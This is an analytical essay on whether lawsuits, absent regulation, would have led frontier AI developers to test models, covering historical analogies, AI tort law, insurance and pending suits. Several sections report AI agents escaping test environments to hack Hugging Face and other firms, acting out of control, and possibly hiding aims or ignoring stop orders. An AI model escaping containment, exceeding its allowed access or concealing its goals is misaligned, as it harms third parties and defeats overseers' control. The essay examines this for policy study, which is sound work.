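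The stricter count is probably the fairer one for cars. Since July 2026, the steering-column test has no longer applied to cars certified under the frontal crash test with dummies (NHTSA, 2026). The dummy test's own standard kept changing after 1987 and came to require airbags in all cars and light trucks by 1998, as Kratzke (1995) recounts in *Regulatory History of Automatic Crash Protection in FMVSS 208*.

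Regulation was slow too, taking an average of 22 years to produce binding tests. That is shorter than the minimum wait of 43 years for liability counted from 1916, but longer than the minimum of four or eleven years counted from 1963. More importantly, regulation did eventually produce binding tests in all three fields, so its lags are measurements, while the figures for liability are only lower limits and the true waits could have been much longer. However, the regulatory lags are counted from the passage of a statute, so they leave out the time the public spent waiting for one.

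### Three famous cases

Cars, drugs and household products are a seriously flawed sample because they are well known partly for the landmark laws they each led to. If manufacturers of some other product had begun testing every model because they feared lawsuits, Congress would have had less reason to legislate, and fewer historians would have written about it. Choosing fields that ended in a statute therefore makes it likely from the start that the sample will include no cases where liability produced safety testing.

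*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) shows how badly this can mislead. Scholars had studied a few fast-growing economies, such as South Korea, Taiwan and Brazil, noticed that their governments all kept tight control of labour, and concluded that such control helped growth. When Geddes examined a much larger group of developing countries, the relationship disappeared, because governments in poor, stagnant countries repressed workers just as often.

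Her remedy is to define the whole population of cases and study all of it or a random sample. Here that would mean listing many kinds of product, from ladders to machine tools, and recording when and why systematic testing of each began. Some of those histories might well favour liability. Polinsky and Shavell think liability is more useful for products that are not widely sold, because regulators and the buying public pay less attention to them. Cars, medicines and common household goods are very widely sold. Injuries from them make news, so legislators tend to act early, before liability has had much time to work.

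Geddes also found that picking cases by region can have the same effect as picking them by result. Within East Asia, labour control and growth appeared to go together, but growth there was unusually high. The three histories come mostly from the United States, which has an unusual amount of litigation and passed a drug testing law decades before Britain or West Germany did. Including those two countries would add cases but not much information, since their thalidomide victims had a harder time in court.

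### Using a small and disputed reference class

A reference class is the group of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate the difficulty of choosing one with a rodeo that 1,000 people attended and only ten paid for. The task is to estimate the chance that Alfred, who was there, did not pay. The rate of non-payment was 99 per cent in the whole crowd, but Alfred is a former Boy Scout and a Canadian, and the rate was 10 per cent among the former Scouts and a third among the Canadians. Nobody else there was both, so the class that fits him best contains no other cases.

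Restricting a base rate to more similar cases always leaves fewer of them. Roth and Tolbert argue that this problem eases when a forecaster makes predictions about many people, because the forecaster can use the cases on which two models disagree to find out which model is wrong. This method doesn't work for a forecast about a single new technology.

Arguments of this sort easily turn into what the essay *Model Combination and Adjustment* calls "reference class tennis", in which each side insists on its own comparison, such as 1916 or 1963. The essay recommends using several classes, weighting each by its relevance, and then adjusting the result for what is known about causes. *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) tested a related procedure on eight real conflicts. Experts listed similar past cases, rated how similar they were, and matched their outcomes to the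 possible outcomes of the new one. Their forecasts were right 46 per cent of the time, against 32 per cent for experts who didn't use the procedure. The gain is useful, but the experts were predicting decisions, not waiting times.

Weighting the five rows of the table of counts equally gives a 19 per cent chance that liability alone would produce systematic testing within ten years. Readers who think the weak liability of 1916 is the best guide can average only the three rows that start from it or earlier, which gives 9 per cent, while those who think only strong liability matters can average the other two, which gives 34 per cent. The histories therefore support a base rate of between about one in ten and one in three per decade. They do not show that liability never works, or that it usually works within a few years.

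Even that range applies only to dangers like those in the histories. People were already dying in cars, from medicines and from household goods when manufacturers faced these lawsuits, and lawyers and engineers could learn from each death. The three histories include no case in which the threat of lawsuits made companies test for a disaster that had never happened. For frontier AI, the choice of row also depends on whether the law an injured person would face today is closer to that of 1916 or that of 1963.

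## What can frontier AI developers be held liable for today?

As of late 2026, someone injured by an AI model in the United States can sue its developer for negligence, as a motorist could sue a carmaker after *MacPherson* in 1916. The strict liability that American courts began adopting in 1963 is less certain to apply, because it mainly covers products and most courts have not decided whether an AI model is one. Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers, according to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

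### The case for negligence

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, thinks negligence should remain the main rule. The foundation models behind frontier AI systems can do many kinds of work and so can cause many kinds of harm. A developer may also cause harm without selling anything, for example by using a dangerous model only inside the company, publishing it for anyone to download, or failing to stop thieves from copying it. Product liability generally requires a commercial sale or distribution, but negligence applies to anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk of injury.

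In July 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a closed test environment at OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Product liability would fit this case poorly because OpenAI was testing the agents, not supplying them to customers. Even a negligence claim might not help Hugging Face much, because courts readily award damages for bodily injury and property damage, but only in narrow circumstances for purely financial loss.

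Ramakrishnan calls this gap a "remedial black hole". If an AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer cannot sue the agent, and the developer may have had no legal duty to prevent that kind of loss. The same applies if a chatbot talks to a child in a sexual way and causes severe distress but no physical injury. Ramakrishnan wants courts to require developers to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it.

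Victims may also struggle to prove that a developer was careless, because the company holds the evidence. Under Ramakrishnan's proposed "behavioral malfunction doctrine", a jury could infer carelessness from the model's behaviour alone, for example if it had urged a child to commit suicide. Courts already allow a similar inference when a bottle explodes, which is how the waitress in *Escola* won. But no court has yet adopted either proposal for AI.

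Ramakrishnan mainly objects that stricter rules could keep useful models off the market. A model that finds weaknesses in software helps both hackers and the people who repair the software. A developer that had to pay for every attack, but earned only a small part of the benefit from the repairs, might restrict the model too much. This is a good reason to prefer a negligence standard for misuse of a widely useful model, but a weaker one for an agent that breaks into another company's systems during a test, since the public gains nothing from the break-in.

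### Is an AI model a product?

The first important ruling came in a wrongful death suit in Florida. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell, took his own life in February 2024. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) recounts that he had become deeply attached to a chatbot on Character.AI. Garcia argued that the chatbot was a defectively designed product. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports the company's reply that strict liability did not apply because software is not a tangible good. On 21 May 2025 a federal judge let the claim proceed.

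Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes *Garcia* as extending to chatbots the reasoning that courts had already used for social media platforms. But *Garcia* was a preliminary ruling by one trial court, and no appeals court reviewed it because the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and the plaintiffs in four related cases. Ramakrishnan writes that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reported that OpenAI was still arguing in October 2026 that ChatGPT is not a product.

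The judge in *Garcia* also treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design, such as a missing age check, but not where they concerned the ideas or expression in the conversations. American courts have long been reluctant to impose strict liability for information. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher strictly liable to two people who had poisoned themselves by relying on its guide to wild mushrooms, though it suggested that software might be different. If a model explained how to grow a dangerous virus, its developer would probably compare the answer to the mushroom guide, and the victims would reply that the defect was a missing safeguard.

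Other torts, such as defamation, may cover harmful words. In July 2026, Google lost its bid to end a defamation suit over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

### Crimes committed with a model's help

Many of the worst dangers of frontier AI involve a criminal using a model to make a weapon or attack a computer network. Courts often hold only the criminal responsible for a deliberate crime, but a company can also be liable if the crime was foreseeable and the company had a duty to guard against it.

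Suits over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 are testing this rule. One plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI answered that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In a later motion covering three suits, OpenAI argued that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information. If the court accepts that argument, people injured in an attack planned with a model's help would find it much harder to sue.

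Courts have let some related cases proceed without deciding who is liable. In one, a man killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly supported his delusion that she was plotting against him. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to halt a suit over the deaths while a similar suit continued in state court (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The same day, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account blocked for several weeks (Bloomberg Law, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). A court can therefore act before an injury, but in that case a woman could identify the man she feared.

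A developer's own tests may make a crime easier to foresee. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. After a biological attack, victims could cite that report to show that OpenAI knew of the danger. They would still have to prove that the attacker had used the model and probably would not have succeeded without it.

It is less clear who is responsible when an AI agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it, and no one told it to. In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that a person, not the AI agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law. According to a commentary under Techdirt's *negligence* tag, the hard part is deciding which person that is.

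### Abnormally dangerous activities

Some activities are subject to strict liability even when nobody sells a product. The standard example is blasting with dynamite. Under the American Law Institute's current statement of the rule, the activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

No court is known to have applied this rule to AI development. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so the second condition might be easy to meet. The first is harder, because developers would argue that their safeguards make the risk acceptable. A plaintiff would also have to persuade the court to treat training frontier models as a separate activity from using chatbots, which is now very common.

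Several legal scholars want courts or legislatures to go further than negligence. Renee Henson argues for treating AI as an abnormally dangerous activity when it causes catastrophic harm. Gabriel Weil supports strict liability for advanced AI together with punitive damages, and Anat Lior and Christiane Wendehorst also argue for strict liability. Matthew Scherer's 2016 proposal is the most directly connected to testing. It would ordinarily apply strict liability to AI that a specialist agency had not certified as safe, so a developer could reduce its legal risk by having its system certified.

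### The suits now in court

The suits over chatbots and self-harm are the most numerous. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). In February 2026 a San Francisco judge approved coordinating twelve cases against OpenAI, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reported. At least five concern deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif.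 judge maps path forward* (2026). In August the judge was still appointing lead lawyers, so the main questions of liability may take years to settle. But only two months after the Raine suit, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models, which already covered self-harm. The suit probably contributed, but OpenAI was also facing press coverage, a Senate hearing and a federal inquiry.

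State governments are asking courts for broader orders. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and harming children. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the state asked for an order to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, but it did not say the suit was the reason. In October eight more states sued, seeking to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values, which would require some way of testing for alignment.

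On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to stop them from developing more advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they rely on California's law against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance. Their filing, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites the July escape and later incidents in which AI agents allegedly entered an Australian health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also quotes company leaders on the risk of catastrophe. Because the nonprofits seek an order to stop the companies rather than damages for an injured client, the suit could in principle address a disaster before it happens.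 A judge may well hesitate to halt a whole industry under a general law on business practices.

No court is known to have ruled on a catastrophic or near-catastrophic harm from a frontier model. The 2026 intrusions are warnings of what agents might do, but they caused nothing like the loss of life that people fear from a biological attack.

### What legislatures have done

American legislators have proposed many changes to AI liability and enacted a few. These are among the most relevant:

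| Measure | Status | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 | Enacted 2025 | A defendant cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously |
| California SB 243 | Enacted 2025 | People injured by certain violations of its rules on companion chatbots can sue |
| California SB 53 | Enacted 2025 | Frontier developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted 2025 | Similar duties for frontier developers |
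| Rhode Island S0358 | Proposed 2025 | Developers could be liable to people who were not users, even if the developers had been careful |
| California SB 813 | Proposed 2025 | Developers that met outside safety standards would get some protection from suits |
| AI LEAD Act (federal) | Proposed 2025 | Injured people could sue developers in a federal claim based on product liability |

California's ban on the autonomy defence stops a developer from arguing that its AI agent caused the harm on its own, but the victim must still prove their case. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not let injured people sue for violations, but they could influence negligence cases. If a developer published a plan to test its models and then did not follow it, a plaintiff would use that failure as evidence of carelessness.

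SB 813 would have rewarded testing more directly by protecting developers from suits if they met the outside standards. This only works if the standards are demanding and someone competent checks compliance. AI Frontiers warned in 2025 of a shortage of qualified independent auditors.

Some federal politicians want to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on many of them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Faegre Drinker's *Potential Challenges to State AI Laws; Senate Hearing on AI* (2025) reported that in November the White House drafted an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. President Trump signed a version in December. The order alone could not repeal state tort law. Families were still suing OpenAI in California's courts in October 2026, when Tech Justice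 Law (2026) announced three new cases alleging negligence and product liability.

Another proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would combine a federal override with a duty on AI developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce that duty. Depending on its final wording, the act could replace some of the state rules that plaintiffs now use.

The European Union has gone further than the United States in treating software as a product. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly includes software and AI systems, whether they run on a customer's device or in the cloud. An injured person must prove that a defect caused them damage, but does not have to prove negligence.

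The directive also makes defects and causation easier to prove. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume that its product was defective if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant has shown that it is likely but technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult. This could help people harmed by a model whose developer cannot fully explain its behaviour. If a defective product causes harm, the developer is still liable when a third party contributed to that harm, so a European court might be less ready to dismiss a case about misuse.

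Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a hacked company could not. They can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property or lost data, and not for property or data used only for work. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. In most countries, a developer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer that chose not to run a known test could not use this defence.

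In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue for negligence. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume, in some cases, that a developer's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Negligence claims in Europe therefore still depend mainly on each country's own law.

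### What insurers will cover

Many insurers have limited what they cover in response to these uncertainties. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a broader "absolute" AI exclusion for some policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. By July 2026 Claims Journal was reporting growing interest in AI exclusions. A business that uses AI may therefore have less cover than it expects, and its insurer has less reason to study the risk.

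Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI, some of which depend on tests. Since 2018, Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems that its own specialists have assessed. Armilla, a Canadian company backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, evaluates AI tools and covers losses when they perform worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, has published a safety standard for AI agents and combines insurance with audits against that standard.

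With these policies, as with Hartford's boiler insurance, someone examines the risk before the insurer accepts it. But they mostly cover a business's use of a particular tool, where mistakes are fairly common and a tester can count them. No insurer is publicly known to require dangerous capability evaluations as a condition of a frontier developer's liability cover. These evaluations test whether a model could cause or enable serious harm, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon.

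The possible losses may be too large to insure. According to the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic told prospective investors in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

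## How soon, and for which dangers, would liability have brought testing to frontier AI?

Developers were testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities before anyone sued over a death linked to a chatbot. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about six months testing and adjusting it, with help from more than 50 outside experts. Some of the experts tried to get the model to give advice on making weapons or breaking into computers. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, checked whether the model could copy itself to other machines and gather money, and concluded from early trials that it could not. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over her son's death 19 months later, in October 2024.

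### Testing without lawsuits

| Date | Step | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI publishes results of its tests on GPT-4 | Voluntary |
| July 2023 | Seven companies promise the White House to test models before release | Voluntary |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes a safety framework that ties a model's test results to the safeguards it needs | Voluntary |
| October 2023 | President Biden orders developers of the largest models to report their test results | Compulsory reporting, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
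| November 2023 | Britain and the United States announce government institutes to test models | Voluntary for developers |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks | Voluntary |
| August 2025 | The EU's AI Act begins to require evaluations of the most capable general-purpose models | Compulsory |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect | Compulsory framework, but the developer chooses the tests |
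| September 2026 | Companies sign an accord with the White House | Voluntary |

Under the 2026 accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose auditors before knowing exactly what the auditors will check.

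OpenAI tested GPT-4 more than two years before the EU's duty began, so statutes did not start the practice either. The companies justified their tests by the danger of the technology. OpenAI wrote about the risk that models might give weapons advice or seek power, and Anthropic presented its framework as a response to catastrophic risk. Neither cited lawsuits. A company that feared being sued might not announce it, but the dates also suggest that lawsuits mattered little at the start.

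Anthropic did give liability some thought. In 2024 it asked California lawmakers to concentrate on "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", according to Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?*, but by then it had been testing its models for more than a year.

To isolate the effect of lawsuits, the estimates below assume a world without government institutes, accords or AI safety laws, in which developers have no particular worry about catastrophe. Customers would still have demanded reliable models, but they would have had little reason to pay for tests of whether a model could help a stranger make a weapon. The estimates run from OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 until all the leading developers would be testing every new frontier model for a given danger by a set method.

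### How quickly could courts act?

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) makes the best case that liability works slowly. It points out that a claim can take several years, or even decades, to reach final judgment. Courts develop the law only when a suitable case reaches them, and the parties settle most of the viable claims first, as in Garcia's case.

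They also worry about which companies respond to the threat of a lawsuit. A developer that wrongly thinks its model is safe expects few claims, so it may release the model sooner than a more realistic competitor would. The least worried developers would then release the most models. A rule requiring every developer to test applies regardless of how safe a developer thinks its model is.

But a company may change its behaviour long before a court rules. Van der Merwe and colleagues concede that the prospect of years of expensive litigation can itself deter companies. AI plaintiffs also have advantages that early motorists lacked. The law already lets them sue a company they never dealt with, which motorists could not generally do before *MacPherson*, and specialist lawyers already know how to obtain internal documents and pool evidence across many cases.

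*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that plaintiffs filed 13 complaints against OpenAI on 13 and 14 October 2026. State attorneys general filed eight of them, accusing OpenAI of rushing from one release to the next without enough safety testing. The states' suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so one investigation can support many cases. With Florida's earlier suit, courts in nine states will consider many of the same claims. The complaints came less than four years after ChatGPT's release, whereas the Corvair suits came almost half a century after motorists became able to sue carmakers.

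The speed of adoption helps plaintiffs too. Hundreds of millions of people began using ChatGPT within three years, so a fault that harms one user in a million would have injured hundreds. The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also signed a public statement in 2023 comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so they would now struggle to persuade a jury that nobody could have foreseen serious harm.

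These advantages matter much more for some dangers than others. Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that different AI harms need different liability rules. The delay before liability led to testing would probably vary just as widely.

| Danger | Identifiable victim | Provable cause | Developer able to pay | Earlier harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries to users | Yes | Often, from chat logs | Yes | Yes |
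| Fraud and cyberattacks by others | Yes, but victims may not know that AI was involved | Rarely | Usually | Yes |
| Mass-casualty misuse | Yes, afterwards | Doubtful | No | No |
| Loss of control, small scale | Yes | Yes, if the developer admits it | Yes | Yes, since 2026 |
| Loss of control, catastrophic | Possibly nobody left to sue | Doubtful | No | No |

### Injuries to users

Liability has its best chance of bringing about testing where AI contributes to suicides or delusions, or gives bad medical advice. The family knows who was hurt, the developer can pay, and the conversation is usually on record, so a plaintiff's lawyer can read every message. A boiler inspector in 1869 had to work out what had gone wrong from corroded plates.

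To defend itself, a developer would simulate conversations with distressed, delusional or very young users. It would count how often the model encouraged self-harm, agreed with a delusion or failed to suggest help, and repeat the test after each update. Some conversations would have to be long. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable over many messages, a fault that single-question tests would miss.

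A family that proves a developer skipped such a test still has to show that the test would have prevented the injury. Weil thinks this will often be very hard, because nobody can trace a model's answer through its internal workings. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the burden of proof in such cases. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court allowed a finding of causation when a careless act had raised the risk of a particular kind of accident and an accident of that kind then happened. A court that applied this reasoning to a skipped test would remove one of the main obstacles for families.

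OpenAI expanded its mental health tests just under three years after it released ChatGPT and two months after Adam Raine's parents sued. A company without OpenAI's existing tests and safety staff would have needed longer, and competitors might have waited to see whether the suits succeeded. Three to eight years therefore seems a reasonable estimate of the delay between release and testing. OpenAI took roughly three years, and eight would allow time for appeals and for slower companies.

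That is much faster than the historical base rate of one in ten to one in three per decade. The chat logs and the number of simultaneous suits justify some of the difference, but the estimate relies heavily on one company's response. The estimate would be too optimistic if courts decided that a harmful conversation is protected speech, or that the user alone is responsible for a suicide.

### Fraud and cyberattacks by third parties

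A person whose bank password has been stolen may never learn that the thief used an AI model, let alone which one. Van der Merwe and colleagues use this example to show why victims will often have nobody to sue. Even when investigators find the thief, several companies may have been involved, including one that adapted the model and another that sold access to it.

Some developers can also make the evidence harder to find. A developer can keep records when people use a model through its own servers, but if it publishes the model for anyone to download, an attacker can run it privately. Ramakrishnan observes that because plaintiffs must prove causation, developers have a reason to choose the riskier form of release. Under negligence, a jury might hold that choice against the developer, which would offset some of its benefit.

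Another obstacle is that courts are reluctant to hold a supplier liable for its customer's crime. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that AI is a platform technology, like electricity or the telephone. A telephone company is not liable when a caller defrauds someone, and Ball thinks legislators should deal with such misuse instead. The comparison only partly holds, because an AI model can help write the fraudulent script, and its developer can train it to refuse many harmful requests. A court could therefore reasonably expect more of an AI developer than of a telephone company.

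States may well disagree about developers' liability, as they have over whether gunmakers should pay for shootings. But developers generally sell the same model across the country, so a strict rule in one large state could change testing nationwide. Congress could also override the states, as it did in 2005 when it protected gunmakers from most suits over crimes committed with their products.

The relevant test has two parts. Testers first give the model realistic tasks, such as breaking into a practice network or writing messages that trick people into giving up a password, and compare the results with what an attacker could do without it. They then try to get past the model's safeguards. Developers might do the first part anyway, because companies that defend networks would pay for a model with those skills. They would have less commercial reason to test how easily a criminal could misuse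 it.

If liability has a one in three chance of bringing testing each decade, there is an even chance of testing within about 17 years. Cyberattacks are common and costly, which favours a rate at the upper end of the historical range, but cause is harder to prove than in a car crash. Lawsuits alone could plausibly take 10 to 25 years to bring testing. The delay could fall below ten years if the highest courts of a few large states held that developers must guard against foreseeable crimes.

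### Mass-casualty misuse

A biological attack that killed thousands of people would leave many plaintiffs, but the AI developer would have had little reason to prepare for their claims. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit liability for "enormous" harms, and the developer would be unable to pay the full damages in any case.

Ramakrishnan's figures show how badly this weakens the incentive. A developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of harm, and it can either do nothing about the risk or choose one of three safety programmes. The table adds the cost of each choice to the expected loss, assuming that the firm always has to pay if the disaster happens.

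| Safety programme | Price | Chance of disaster | Expected cost to the firm | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but the firm saves money by choosing the basic one. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence would do better than strict liability here, because a careful firm could escape liability. That is true of the advanced programme. If courts excused any firm that adopted it, the firm's total cost would be $50 million, which is less than $60 million. But the comprehensive programme costs $200 million even if the court excuses the firm, while doing nothing costs the firm only $100 million on average.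 With these numbers, no rule that threatens only the firm's assets can make the comprehensive programme worth buying.

A developer already facing bankruptcy could become more reckless. Ramakrishnan describes a company that has caused a huge loss and is waiting for trial. It will go bankrupt unless it earns an enormous amount quickly, so its best chance may be to rush out a more powerful model. If that model causes another disaster, the company will be no worse off, because it would have gone bankrupt anyway.

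Tests of whether a model could help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack are slow and expensive. Experts in biology question the model, and novices attempt laboratory planning tasks with and without it to measure how much it helps. Developers have run such tests since about 2023, although no one had used a frontier model in a mass-casualty attack. Lawsuits produced no such tests in the three histories, so lawsuits alone would probably take more than 20 years to produce them here, and might never do so. If an attack came sooner, Congress would probably legislate before the courts had resolved the resulting lawsuits, as it did within eight months of the elixir deaths.

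### Loss of control

Van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a program escaping from a developer's test environment and damaging other people's computers. Two years later, in July 2026, two OpenAI models did something similar to Hugging Face (Law360, *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*). In August, Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company, also during a security test (Claims Journal, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, 2026).

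These incidents meet most of the conditions for a successful claim. The victims are companies with lawyers, and OpenAI and Meta have admitted what their models did. A public interest nonprofit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack about two months later. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the suit alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control. In October, Iowa's attorney general brought a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

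However, Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reported in August, about a month before the nonprofit sued, that developers were already reconsidering how they ran such tests, after incidents at three or more firms. They were probably responding more to embarrassment and the wish not to hack anyone else than to any claim for damages.

Victims might also recover little, because tort law rarely covers purely financial losses such as the cost of investigating a break-in. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic treats liability for what autonomous agents do as an unsettled legal question.

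The defensive test for small incidents would put an agent in a sealed imitation of the internet with a few deliberate weak points. Testers would record whether it tried to escape, ignored an order to stop or hid what it was doing, and other engineers would attack the barrier. Lawsuits might have made this routine within five to ten years of ChatGPT's release. Agents capable of such escapes are recent, so most of that period is still to come. The estimate would be longer if victims could not recover their investigation costs.

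The models escaped while their developers were testing them, so lawsuits that encourage better barriers also make dangerous tests more expensive to run. A developer could respond by building a stronger barrier or by testing less.

A model that concealed its aims until it could do serious damage might pass the tests described above, and its first visible failure could be too large for any court to deal with. Lawsuits alone would probably not lead to tests for concealed aims within 20 years, if ever, unless small escapes turned out to have the same causes as large ones.

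### Charging developers for near misses

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) argues that tort law could work even for catastrophes if courts made developers pay for the risk of one while they are still solvent. If a model caused a small harm that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that could have happened.

In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each victim receives an extra $20 million.

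An award of $2 billion is only right if a near miss of this kind is certain to happen and lead to a successful claim. If the chance of that is one in ten, the developer expects to pay $200 million, and the award would have to be $20 billion to have the intended effect. Shavell proposed the same correction for victims who never sue, and it has the same limit, since a company can't pay more than it owns.

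Weil accepts that the idea depends on frequent near misses, or "warning shots". If there were 1,000 for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover a harm 1,000 times as large as the most a developer and its insurers could pay at once. If there were only ten, punitive damages could cover only ten times that amount, which may be far too little. The escapes of 2026 suggest that warning shots occur with autonomous agents. There is much less evidence of them with biological weapons, where a failed attempt may never become public.

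Current law is another barrier. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has indicated that these damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. In the drug trial, nine times the compensation would be $90 million, less than 5 per cent of what Weil calculates is needed.

Weil agrees that courts might take too long to change these rules and wants legislatures to do it, because developers respond to the liability they expect. Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance as a model's dangerous capabilities increase. A developer that could neither convince an insurer to cover it nor raise enough money to cover itself could not release the model. This requirement would probably lead to serious testing quickly, but it would work much like premarket approval, with an insurer in place of the regulator. It would also come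 from a statute, so it does not shorten the estimate of how long lawsuits alone would take.

A legislature willing to pass such a law could require tests instead. Weil replies that nobody yet knows which tests would make a very capable model safe. A regulator can enforce known precautions, but a developer that must pay for any harm its model causes has a reason to look for new ones. This gives liability an advantage over a fixed list of tests, but only for harms that developers expect to pay for.

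### The cost of broader liability

Dean Ball, who favours private certification of AI developers, thinks the United States has already tried to improve safety through strict liability and failed. Ball writes in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* that the reformers behind strict liability expected companies and insurers to compete on safety. Instead, the cost of insurance for doctors rose by 30 per cent a year in the late 1970s and early 1980s, vaccine makers left the market, and towns removed diving boards from their pools. Ball calls the evidence on lives saved mixed, which fairly describes the accident studies.

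Ball's leading example is weaker. A jury awarded $289 million, later reduced to about $21 million, to a groundskeeper who blamed the weedkiller Roundup for his cancer. Ball says the jury overruled the scientific authorities, including the World Health Organization. But in 2015 the WHO's cancer research agency had classified Roundup's active ingredient as probably carcinogenic, so the jury was choosing between authorities that disagreed.

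Ball complains that doctors who feared malpractice suits ordered tests their patients did not need, which supports the idea that liability can produce testing quickly. AI developers might likewise run many cheap tests that look good in court and few of the difficult ones that reveal an unfamiliar danger. Testing would then come sooner but improve safety less.

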